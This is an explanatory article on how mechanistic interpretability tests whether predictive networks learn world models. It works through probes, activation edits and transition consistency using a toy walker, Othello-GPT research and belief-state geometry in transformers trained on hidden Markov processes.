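# Reading learned world models from activations: what interpretability shows about how predictive networks represent state transitions

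## States, transitions and how to look for them inside a network

A world model in a neural network is an internal representation of the state of some process, together with a way of updating it, that the network uses to produce its outputs. Engineers build a world model into some systems as a module that predicts the effect of each action. Other networks learn only to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word of a text or the next move of a game, and get no description of the process behind the sequence. Such a network may still learn to represent that process, or it may rely on regularities in the data that happen to predict well. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside trained networks, try to find out which by examining the numbers a network computes while making its prediction.

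### A walker on five positions

A walker moves along a line of five positions, numbered 1 to 5. It starts at 1 and at each step moves one place left (L) or right (R). It never tries to go left from 1 or right from 5, and where both moves are possible, a coin flip decides. A network receives the moves so far and gives probabilities for the next one. Language models learn from text through the same kind of next-step prediction. After R R L the walker is at 2, so the best prediction gives L and R equal probability. After R L it is back at 1, so the next move must be R.

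The state of a process is the set of facts at one moment that matter for what happens next. For the walker, the state is its position, because once you know the position, the earlier moves don't help you predict what happens next. An observation is what the network receives, here a single move, and it may only partly reveal the state. For example, an R on its own could mean that the walker has arrived at 2, 3, 4 or 5. The transition rule is the function that gives the next state from the current state and the action, s′ = f(s, a). For the walker, f(2, R) = 3 and f(2, L) = 1. In other processes, the rule gives probabilities for several next states.

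Because the walker always starts at 1, its moves determine its position exactly. If the start were unknown and all five positions were equally likely, an observer could only hold a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states given the observations so far. After R R, an ideal observer would assign probability 1/2 to position 3 and 1/4 to each of positions 4 and 5. Position 3 is more likely because a walker that starts at 1 must move R first.

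A network can predict the next move without representing the full state. Positions 2, 3 and 4 all permit the same two moves, so it could represent them alike and still predict correctly. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found such grouping in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, where they retrained networks from lattice problems and the board game Othello on small new tasks. The networks generalised according to the set of legal next moves more than according to the state itself. But grouping positions this way loses information needed one step later, because R takes the walker from 3 to 4, where both moves are legal, but from 4 to 5, where only L is.

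### Two ways to arrive at position 2

Two networks could predict the walker equally well but work quite differently. Suppose the walker starts at 1 and moves R R L. One network keeps a running position, which it updates from 1 to 2, then to 3, then back to 2. The other computes the position from scratch at each prediction as 1 + (number of R) − (number of L), which here gives 1 + 2 − 1 = 2.

Counting is a realistic possibility. A recurrent network carries a vector from each step to the next, which suits it to keeping track of a position as it goes. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, processes a whole sequence in parallel, and its attention layers can gather information from all earlier items at once. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer can reproduce any process with finitely many states and a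 deterministic rule using far fewer layers than steps, since the number of layers need grow only with the logarithm of the sequence length. They call such solutions shortcuts. One of their cases is a line of positions where a move into a wall leaves the walker in place. Plain counting fails there because L R ends at 2 and R L ends at 1, even though both sequences have the same counts. Two layers are still enough, using a construction that detects the nearest visit to a wall in parallel.

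They also trained shallow transformers on many such processes and found that ordinary training does produce shortcuts. Those shortcuts worked poorly out of distribution (on inputs unlike the training data, such as longer sequences). So which method a network uses matters in practice, even where the two give identical answers on familiar data.

### The tools

Activations are the numbers that a network computes while processing an input. In a transformer, most analyses concern the residual stream, which is a vector kept for each item in the sequence. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) studies transformers with eight blocks of layers and vectors of 512 numbers. Each item therefore has nine such vectors, one at the input and one after each block, and the walker's position could appear in one or several of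 them.

A probe is a small model that learns to predict a chosen quantity from the activations of a frozen network. For the walker, a researcher runs the network on thousands of move sequences, records the activation vector z after each move, pairs it with the true position, fits the probe and tests it on new sequences. A linear probe computes Wz + b, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. A nonlinear probe is usually a small network with one hidden layer, which can extract quantities encoded in more complex ways but can also do more of the computation itself. The position probe succeeds on both of the walker's networks, because counting and updating both produce the position. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that probes detect correlations, and a good score does not imply that the network uses the quantity.

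A probe's score means little without baselines. One baseline is to shuffle the labels, pairing each activation vector with the position from another sequence. Any remaining accuracy comes from the probe and the label frequencies. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, report their probe errors as a percentage of the error under such shuffling. Another baseline is to fit the same probe to an untrained network with random weights, or directly to the raw inputs, which shows how much a probe could recover without any learning by the network. This baseline can be high. In an artificial world of two moving discs, Brodjian and colleagues found that nonlinear probes on an untrained network came within 0.03 of the trained network's score (on a scale where 1 is perfect) in all but one version of the world.

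An intervention is an edit to activations, made to see whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. One method uses the probe in reverse. If a linear probe reads position as w·z + b, then adding 2w/‖w‖² to the activations is the smallest change that moves its reading from 2 to 4. Another method copies in activations from a run in which the walker was at 4. Neither is certain to work. In the world of discs, Brodjian and colleagues could edit activations along their linear probe's direction so that the probe read exactly the intended state, but the predicted image hardly changed.

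Unlike the methods above, a sparse autoencoder does not require the researcher to know in advance what to look for. It is a network trained without labels to reconstruct activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For the walker, it might find a feature that is active only at position 5. The dictionary is larger than the activation vector because of superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so that features overlap and can interfere. The reconstruction loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. When the reconstructed activations replaced the originals, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computation.

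### Overwriting the position

An intervention can help distinguish the running position from the fresh count. After the network processes R R L, we can overwrite the internal 2 with a 4 and then supply one more move. The network will continue from 4 if it updates a running position, but if it recounts, it will count the moves again, and the intervention hasn't changed those.

| Move after the edit | Network with a running position | Network that counts afresh |
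| --- | --- | --- |
| R | position 5, predicts L only | position 3, predicts L or R |
| L | position 3, predicts L or R | position 1, predicts R only |

Trying both moves is important. If a researcher tried only R and the network predicted L as expected, the edit might simply have pushed the output towards L, with no position involved. If the same edit followed by L leaves both moves open, that explanation fails, because the effect of the edit depends on the move in the way the transition rule requires.

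Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran a test of this kind on language models with about 7 billion parameters. They trained the models to write down the state after each move of a walk among eight states. Part of each state follows from a tally of the moves, and the rest is a single hidden bit that depends on their order. The researchers flipped the hidden bit in the activations at the current state and left the written text unchanged. In two versions of the walk, the next hidden bit matched the result of applying the move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, against about 2% for edits of equal rank in unrelated directions. When they changed the move, the result changed accordingly.

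The researchers also copied in activations from a real run whose next step differed from the one the current move required. In one version, the model followed the current move on 80% of items and the copied run's continuation on the other 20%. This is good evidence that the edit supplied a state rather than a ready-made answer. But these models had been trained to write out every intermediate state, so the result doesn't show whether plain next-step prediction produces anything similar.

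*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) reports a cleaner case in a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly. When one vector at step 8 was replaced with the corresponding vector from another input, all 237 edited runs in each of ten networks exactly followed the states implied by the new vector for the remaining 24 steps.

A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one. The edit may have missed the place where the network stores the position, or the network may keep a running position but also be able to rebuild it from the moves. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports, for example, that transplanting a record of where objects were into a language model shifted many of its answers, but when the model reasoned in writing first, it went back over the text and the effect disappeared. For the walker, then,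 a next position that follows the edit is strong evidence that the network keeps a running position, but one that doesn't is only weak evidence for counting.

### When a representation counts as a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition that researchers can test. They split the network in two at some intermediate point. The first part, f₁, turns the input X into a representation Z, and the second part, f₂, turns Z into the output Y. Behind the input lies a world W, which produces the data through an observation function α. The network contains a world model M if a simple function g, such as a linear probe, recovers from Z what a simple description φ of the world would give directly:

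g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w), for every state of affairs w in the world.

For the walker, w is the actual walk, α records the moves, Z is the residual stream at some layer, and φ(w) is the place where the walker ends up. The equation holds if a probe on Z returns that place. Real networks satisfy it only approximately. The requirement that g and φ be simple matters because an arbitrarily complicated g could extract almost anything from almost any activations, and we would then learn more about g than about the network.

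The definition concerns what happens inside the network, so accuracy on the task is not enough to meet it. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say the table has a model of the game.

The representation must also not be a trivial consequence of the data or the task. Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no comparably simple function recovers M straight from the input. The walker, as described so far, fails this condition when the probes are linear. If each R is written as +1 and each L as −1, the position is 1 plus the sum of the inputs, so a linear probe could recover it from the raw input without the network.

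Allowing moves into a wall, but giving them no effect, fixes this problem. After two moves, the walker is at 1 for L L, 2 for L R, 1 for R L and 3 for R R. If position were a linear function of the moves, the positions for L L and R R would have the same sum as those for L R and R L, but the sums are 4 and 3. Finding the position with a linear probe would now mean that the network had computed more than a linear function of the moves.

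The corresponding condition on the output is that no simple function recovers M from Y. Li and colleagues call a world model that meets this condition "emergent", but they don't mean that it appears suddenly in training. A network that only predicts the walker's next move meets the condition, since its ideal output is the same at positions 2, 3 and 4. If the network's task were to print the walker's position, the condition would fail because the task itself would force the representation.

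Neither condition establishes that the second half of the network uses M. Li and colleagues therefore add a causal condition that the value of M must determine at least some varying aspect of the output, which researchers check by intervention. Their example is a single neuron in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The neuron's value tracked the sentiment of the text. When the experimenters fixed it at 0, the network produced negative text, and when they fixed it at 1, the network produced positive text. The neuron did not determine every character, so the world model was causal but incomplete. A complete world model is conceivable for the walker, because its position fully determines the next-move probabilities.

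All of this concerns the state at one moment. Li and colleagues explicitly leave the effect of actions to future work. On the walled line, a network can meet their criteria whether it recomputes the position from scratch at each step or updates the previous one, so we need another condition to draw conclusions about the transition rule.

### Transition consistency

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider state one for networks that predict the consequences of actions:

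f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)), for every state s and action a.

Here s is the true state, say position 2, and a is the action, say R. The function f is the true transition rule, so f(s, a) is 3. The function r gives the network's internal encoding of a state, so r(2) is its activation pattern when the walker is at 2. The function f̂ is the network's own update, which takes an encoded state and an action and produces the next encoded state. The left side encodes position 2 and then applies the network's update for R. The right side applies the true rule to get position 3 and then encodes it. Transition consistency requires the two sides to be equal for every legal pair of position and move, which gives eight equations on the original line.

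Suppose the network stores the position in one number, with r(s) = 10s. If its update adds 10 for R and subtracts 10 for L, then f̂(20, R) = 30 = r(3), and likewise for the other seven pairs. If the update adds only 9 for R, each R step is off by just 1. But in a rollout, where each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, the errors build up. Four R moves from position 1 give 46 instead of 50, which puts the predicted position at 4.6 instead of 5. A probe on the encodings of true positions would not detect this error, because r is correct. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider produced the same effect in a simulated pole-balancing task by adding noise only to the transitions. The state remained fully decodable while the rollouts deteriorated.

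The equation also rules out legal-move grouping. If 2, 3 and 4 share one encoding, then f̂, given that encoding and R, must return the same encoding for the step from 2 to 3 but the encoding of 5 for the step from 4 to 5. No function can return two different outputs for the same input.

A network can meet this requirement perfectly and still lose information about the state. For example, it could encode all five positions as 0 and always update 0 to 0. It could also record only whether the position is odd or even, because every move switches between the two. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also require r to give different encodings to different states.

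The notation assumes that the encoding depends on where the walker is and not on the route, so R and R R L must both produce r(2). It also assumes that the network has an update f̂. The systems that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider study contain one as a separate component, but a transformer that predicts moves may not. A researcher could still fit an f̂ to successive activations of the counting network, and the equation would hold even though the network never applies it. Overwriting the position and supplying a move tests whether the network itself performs the update.

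### Three claims of increasing strength

Findings about world models inside networks support one or more of the following claims, each of which requires more evidence than the last.

1. The state can be decoded. A probe recovers the walker's position from the activations of the trained network, and does so clearly better than from shuffled labels, an untrained network or the raw moves.
2. The network uses the state. Changing the encoded position from 2 to 5 changes the prediction from "L or R" to "L only". A network that counts could pass this test if the edit lands after the count is complete and before the network turns it into a prediction. At the next move it would simply count again.
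3. The network has the transition rule. After an edit to position 4, the move R leads to 5 and the move L leads to 3, and the same agreement holds for the other positions and moves. A network may have the rule only in part, for instance by updating correctly in the middle of the line and wrongly beside the walls, so a handful of successful edits at positions 2 and 3 would not establish it.

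## Board positions inside a network trained on Othello moves

Othello is a two-player board game on an 8 × 8 grid. It is useful for looking for states inside a network because the list of moves doesn't directly contain the board position, but a short program can compute the position from the moves.

The game starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares. Black moves first, and the players take turns placing a disc on an empty square. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The player then flips all the trapped discs to their own colour. A player with no legal move must pass.

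Because of the flips, the colour of a disc can depend on moves made elsewhere. With rows labelled A to H from the top and columns labelled 1 to 8, C5 lies directly above D5. At the start, D5 holds a white disc. Black can open at C5, which traps D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. If White replies at C6, White's discs at C6 and E4 trap D5 diagonally and turn it white again. If White replies at C4 instead, D5 stays black. Neither list of moves includes D5, so its colour must be inferred from how the moves interact.

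The state of the game is the contents of the 64 squares and whose turn it is. Each observation is one move. Under the transition rule, the player places a disc and flips the opponent's trapped discs, and then the turn passes to the opponent.

### A network that plays legally

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves. It has eight layers, activation vectors of 512 numbers, and a vocabulary of one symbol for each of the 60 squares where a player can move. Nothing in the input indicates that the squares form a grid or that discs have colours. The main training set held 20 million games of random legal moves. The researchers trained a second network on about 140,000 championship games.

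On new games, the first network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The rate was 5.17% for the network trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the network had memorised its games, the researchers trained another copy on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of Black's four possible openings. That copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time, so memorised sequences can't explain the result.

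Passes are harder because the list of moves doesn't mark them, so the network can infer only from the board that the same player moves twice in a row. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that 99.94% of the released network's predictions were legal overall, compared with 98.67% immediately after a pass.

### Decoding the board

Li and colleagues trained 64 probes, one per square, to classify the square as black, white or empty. They fitted linear and nonlinear versions to the activations after each layer of the network. The table gives the lowest error each kind of probe reached at any layer.

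| Probe | Network trained on random games | Network trained on championship games | Untrained network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 20.4% | 23.6% | 26.7% |
| Nonlinear | 1.7% | 9.4% | 25.4% |

A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time, so the 25.4% error rate for the untrained network means that even its activations contain a good deal of information about the board. This is unsurprising, because a square is occupied if someone has moved there, and a linear function of the moves can express that. Working out a disc's colour requires more computation. The large gap between 25.4% and the trained network's 1.7% suggests that the trained network does most of this computation, rather than the probe.

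The researchers concluded that the network's representation of the board is essentially nonlinear. This conclusion turned out to be wrong, but their next experiment succeeded.

### Playing on an edited board

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses the board by changing one square in its activations. They chose a target board B′ that differed from the real one in a single disc. They then adjusted the activation vector x by gradient descent until the probe read the target:

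x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from B′, and α sets the size of each step. They edited the activations at the latest move only, starting at a middle layer and repeating the edit at every later layer. The repetition matters because each layer gathers information from earlier moves, whose activations still reflect the original board.

If the edited board has N legal moves, the network's N most probable moves should be exactly those. The error is the number of illegal moves among the N plus the number of legal moves missing from them, so each mistake counts twice. On 1,000 boards that legal play can reach, the average error was 0.12 with the edit, or about one wrong move per 17 boards, and 2.68 without it.

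They also tried 1,000 boards that legal play cannot reach, and the average error on these was 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the edit. These boards are the more convincing test because none could have appeared in the training games, so the network can't have learned which moves tend to follow them. It must combine the contents of the squares in roughly the way that the rule for legal moves requires.

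The same edits can show which squares matter for a particular move. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the squares whose discs made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too. That makes sense, because strong players consider the whole board when choosing a move.

### Mine, yours and empty

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network but replaced the labels "black", "white" and "empty" with "mine" (the square holds a disc of the player about to move), "yours" (it holds a disc of the opponent) and "empty". With the new labels, the accuracy of a linear probe rose from at most 75.0% to 99.6%.

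Whether a disc is black depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, which can explain why the labels make such a difference. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when m × p = 1. Suppose the activations contain m and p, and a linear probe scores "black" as am + bp + c. The scores for the two black cases, m = p = 1 and m = p = −1, add up to 2c, and so do the scores for the two white cases. So no choice of a, b and c can score both black cases above both white ones. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which would explain why the nonlinear probes did so well.

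Nanda and colleagues also report a baseline of about 35% for a linear probe on an untrained network. This number is hard to interpret because always answering "empty" would score about 53% on the original data. The black-and-white probe on the same trained network is a better comparison.

The new labels also make editing much simpler. The researchers changed one of the opponent's discs into one of the current player's by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. This reduced the average error from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly below the gradient method's 0.12. They could also remove a disc by adding the "empty" direction.

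The labels also change the form of the transition rule. After Black opens at C5, White is about to move, so the black disc on C5 is "yours". After White replies at C6, Black is about to move, and the same disc is now "mine", although it was not flipped. D5, which White has just flipped, was "yours" before the move and is still "yours" after it. A disc's label therefore changes at every move unless the disc is flipped, so a researcher who looked for flips as changes in the decoded board would pick out the discs that had not been flipped.

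Nanda and colleagues warn generally against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. They imagine a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity. So a network may still represent the state linearly in other variables when a linear probe fails. A successful edit through a nonlinear probe, as in 2022, also doesn't establish which variables the network uses.

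*How High Is 0.6?* estimates how much of a probe's score reflects flips by comparing it with a baseline that predicts each square from summaries of the moves and never simulates a flip. The fullest summary includes whether anyone has moved on the square, which player did and how long ago, so it describes the board as it would be if discs never changed colour. Only the part of a probe's score above this baseline is evidence that the network computes flips. By this measure too, the evidence for a world model is strongest when squares are labelled relative to the player about to move.

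### Smaller networks

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained versions of Othello-GPT with one to eight layers. Even the smallest, with one layer and one attention head, predicted a legal move about 95% of the time. A linear probe read the board from the first layer of the eight-layer network with 90.8% accuracy, and did about as well on a one-layer network.

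In their editing test, the researchers took a game and two possible next moves. They gave the network the game with the second move, then edited the activations at one layer so that the probe read the board the first move would have produced. If the network uses the board at that layer, its predictions should then resemble those it makes after the first move. In the eight-layer network, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect, although the board could be decoded most accurately there. A network with four layers and one head gave similar results to the full-size one, but the edits did not work in one-layer networks.

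A one-layer network has a decodable board that it doesn't appear to use, probably because only a simple readout follows the layer that computes it. Whether a move is legal depends on a combination of squares, which that readout cannot evaluate. In a deeper network, the middle layers finish computing the board, leaving several layers that can use it.

### Other architectures and other tools

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language-model architectures, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, so the ability to play legally doesn't depend on one architecture.

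They argue that probes are weak evidence for a world model. A probe can pick up spurious correlations, and 64 separate probes don't show how the network arranges the squares relative to one another. They instead compared networks directly, by running two on the same games and fitting a linear map from one network's final-layer activations to the other's. For networks trained on random games, the cosine similarity after this mapping was between 74% and 93%. When they learned the map without using information about which activations belonged to the same moves, it was between 73% and 97%.

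This is probably weaker evidence than the probes, although Yuan and Søgaard regard it as stronger. The networks they aligned had trained on only 20,000 games, and their top predictions on random games were still illegal between 27% and 38% of the time, so it is doubtful that they represented the board accurately. Two networks that receive the same moves could have similar activations just because both represent the move number or which squares are occupied. The comparison also involves no edits to the activations, so it cannot show what information either network uses.

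In their other new test, the networks predict two moves in succession instead of one. For networks without earlier language training, the error rose to between 2.8% and 5.5%, even after training on all the random games. When a network receives its own first move back as input, predicting the second is another ordinary one-move prediction, which should fail about as rarely as the first. We don't know why it fails more often, so we can't conclude much about the transition rule, including whether the networks have trouble updating the board.

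*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders, which find recurring features without labels. The researchers trained ten autoencoders per layer from different random starting points and recorded which squares the best features tracked. In the first layer, the features mainly tracked corners and edges. In layers 2 and 4, they increasingly tracked central squares, where discs flip often. The linear probes became more accurate with depth, but the neurons that aligned with them showed no such clear pattern on the board.

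Du and colleagues also looked for features that track stable discs, which no later move can flip, and found most of them in layers 2 to 4. The results varied between random starting points, and they acknowledge that the features might represent simpler facts about edges and corners. This is a serious possibility because a disc in a corner is always stable, so a feature that only detected an occupied corner would predict stability there perfectly.

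Autoencoders have not recovered the board better than probes do in this setting. In 2024, Huben and colleagues used them to find only 9 of 180 board-state features. Features found without labels could still have helped when researchers were probing for black and white, though people eventually found the better labels themselves.

### How a transformer can compute the board

Othello-GPT has to work out the board from the list of moves largely in parallel, because its eight layers are too few to update the board one move at a time through a whole game, as a person usually would. At each move, a layer can use only what the layer below it computed for that move and the earlier ones. If the network finishes each board around layer 5, the finished board from the previous move becomes available only at layer 6, when the current board must already be complete. Nanda and colleagues note that updating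 the board move by move would take as many layers as the longest game has moves, which is 60.

Parts of the board state are easy to compute. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about earlier moves to the current position. Immediately after these heads, a linear probe can separate empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to every second move, and those moves all belong to one player unless someone has passed. Information about who placed each disc is therefore available early in the network.

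The flips are more difficult. One neuron shows how the network handles some of them. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe it from earlier work on the network's circuits. It is neuron 421 in layer 1, counting from layer 0, and it follows this rule:

If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

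Here "theirs" means the player who has just moved, so it is the same label as "yours". The four squares lie in a column that runs from the top edge to the centre square D4, which is always occupied. The table shows what actually happens to the other three discs after Black plays A4, assuming nothing outside this column affects them. The rule always makes all three black.

| B4, C4, D4 before the move | B4, C4, D4 after the move | Is the rule right? |
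| --- | --- | --- |
| white, white, black | black, black, black | yes |
| white, black, black | black, black, black | yes |
| white, black, white | black, black, white | wrong about D4 |
| black, white, white | black, white, white | wrong about C4 and D4 |

In the first row, Black traps two white discs between A4 and D4. In the last row, the disc next to A4 is already black, so the move traps nothing in this column and must have been legal along some other line. The rule can't distinguish these cases because it checks only whether the squares are occupied, not their colours. This also allows the rule to work in such an early layer, where occupancy is available but most flips are not.

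The neuron therefore provides a reasonable guess, which other parts of the network have to correct when it is wrong. They evidently do so most of the time, since the final board is over 99% accurate. The "bag of heuristics" hypothesis is that the network computes the whole board this way, by adding up many rules that each cover a few squares and are often but not always right.

Local rules also account for part of the next step, from the board to the legal moves. A move to an empty square is legal if a straight, unbroken line of one or more opposing discs connects that square to one of the player's own discs. There are 960 such patterns across the 60 playable squares, counting every direction and length. A single layer of Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons, so the network has room to store many of them individually.

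Singh and colleagues tried to describe each neuron by a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, the last move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced the neurons that the trees described well with those trees throughout whole layers, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

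In a more precise test, they chose one pattern for each square that makes a move there legal and switched off the neurons that respond to it. For the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 7.9% of positions where a different pattern did. This is good evidence that the neurons do what their trees describe. They clearly don't do it alone, though, because the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of the positions where the chosen pattern made it legal.

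The network doesn't always need to compute the board before it finds the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct legal moves could often be decoded at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler method may be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board after move 30 still changed its predictions as intended, with an average error of 0.112, compared with 1.988 without the edit. The network seems to have more than one way to reach its prediction, and it uses the board even where another method could work.

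### Do many local rules make a transition rule?

A large collection of local rules implements the transition rule if it always gives the right next board. An ordinary Othello program checks the board one line at a time, and if it ran all its checks in parallel, it would look much like a collection of separate rules. The number of rules matters mainly for generalisation. The neuron for A4 doesn't help with the same arrangement in the next column, so the network has to learn that case separately, and it may learn some cases badly.

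The inputs to the rules are a bigger problem. The transition rule takes the previous board and a move, but the neuron for A4 takes the last move and a list of occupied squares, without their previous colours. If most of the network's rules are like this, it computes the board from the whole list of moves. This is closer to the walker's fresh count than to its running position, though the calculation is far more complicated than counting.

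However, Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could identify which discs the latest move had flipped, with an F1 score (a measure that balances missed flips against false alarms) of up to 97%. These flips are the difference between one board and the next. When the researchers removed the "flipped" signal for one disc, the network's predictions moved towards those for a board on which that disc had not flipped, with an average error of 0.486, against 1.686 without the edit. The network therefore represents the latest change and uses it, though less completely than it uses the board. Singh and colleagues also mention circuits, identified by Maar in 2025, that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next. These circuits don't follow simple local rules, so the decision trees would miss them.

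The experiment described for the walker would settle the question. A researcher would edit the board, supply another move and check whether the flips follow from the edited colours. The edits in the Othello studies test the prediction for the next move, so they show that the network uses the state, but not that it updates it. The architecture gives some reason to expect a negative result. An edit to the finished board in layer 5 cannot reach the layers that compute the next board. An edit in the earliest layers could reach them, but the board is still incomplete there.

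Transition consistency also requires that the same board have the same encoding however the game reached it. Whether a network meets this requirement appears to depend on its training data. According to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), Vafa and others found that the network trained on championship games predicted some moves after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The network trained on random games did not have these problems. Random play reaches a much wider range of positions, so a network trained on it has less opportunity to rely on habits of expert play.

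Cao and colleagues looked for the rules of the game in how activations change from move to move. They inserted illegal moves into games and measured the distance between successive activation vectors in layer 5, ‖z(t) − z(t−1)‖, relative to the normal distance at that point in a game. Their score for a move compares the four distances starting at that move with the four before it, and is high when the distances become shorter. A random illegal move scored higher than a random legal one about 68% of the time, against 50% by chance. Applying the same measure to the features of a sparse autoencoder raised this to about 75%.

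The signal was strongest, at about 76%, for moves to empty squares that trapped nothing, and weakest, at about 60%, for moves to occupied squares. The researchers did not edit the activations, and they leave causal claims to future work. Illegal moves are also awkward for studying the transition rule, because the rules of Othello define no next board for them. The shorter steps may reflect only that the game was unlike any in the network's training data.

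## Probabilities over hidden states in transformers trained on random processes

In Othello, the list of moves determines the board. When observations leave the state uncertain, an observer can at best hold a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state. For a simple class of random processes, a short formula gives these probabilities exactly. Researchers can therefore calculate what an ideal observer would believe after any sequence of observations and check whether a trained network represents the same probabilities.

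### Two coins and a hidden switch

A hidden Markov model is a process that emits a symbol at each step and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. Suppose the process has two states, A and B, and each symbol is the result of a coin toss. The coin lands heads with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B. After each toss, the process switches states with probability 0.1.

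Before the first toss, the observer's belief is (0.5, 0.5). The coin lands heads. Bayes' rule multiplies each state's probability by the probability of heads in that state, which gives 0.4 and 0.15, and divides by their sum, 0.55. The belief about the state that produced the toss is therefore (0.727, 0.273). The process may have switched states after the toss, so the probability that it is now in A is 0.9 × 0.727 + 0.1 × 0.273 = 0.682. The new belief is (0.682, 0.318), and the probability that the next toss is heads rises from 0.55 to 0.641.

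A single matrix can do both steps. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits the symbol x and moves to state j. If the row vector η is the current belief, the next belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Here **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator. For heads, the rows of the matrix are (0.72, 0.08) and (0.03, 0.27). Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by this matrix gives (0.375, 0.175), and dividing by their sum, 0.55, gives (0.682, 0.318) again.

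The best predictor needs to track only this belief. Two histories that lead to the same belief imply the same probabilities for all future tosses, so remembering which one occurred can't improve any prediction. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any summary of the past that predicts the whole future as well as the full past does. A count of heads and tails is not a belief state because it omits their order. The probability of A is 0.404 after heads then tails, but 0.505 after tails then heads, because the more recent toss is better evidence about the current state.

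*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) also points out that researchers have to specify which moment a belief refers to. A network edited to represent that the next toss will come from A should predict heads with probability 0.8, but if it is edited to represent that the last toss came from A, it should predict heads with probability 0.75, since the process may have switched. A linear probe can't distinguish these two beliefs because each is a linear function of the other.

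The belief plays the same role here as the walker's position did. It is the predictor's own state, and the formula updates it. Although the process is random, the current belief and the observed symbol determine the new belief exactly.

### A fractal predicted in advance

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, were the first to find this structure in transformers. Their main example is Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The resulting state then emits its own symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer, with activation vectors of 64 numbers, to predict the next symbol from up to ten preceding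 symbols.

A belief about three states is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Each symbol maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy nearer the corner for that symbol. Sequences of two symbols produce nine smaller copies, sequences of three produce 27, and so on, so the set of possible beliefs is a fractal. The theory therefore predicts this pattern before anyone looks at the network.

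To look for the pattern, Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map, b ≈ Wa + c, from the final layer's activations a to the three probabilities b. The mapped activations formed the predicted fractal. It emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the network's predictions did. A map fitted to 20% of the data also reproduced the fractal on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle. This rules out the possibility that a linear map from 64 dimensions could produce the fractal from arbitrary activations.

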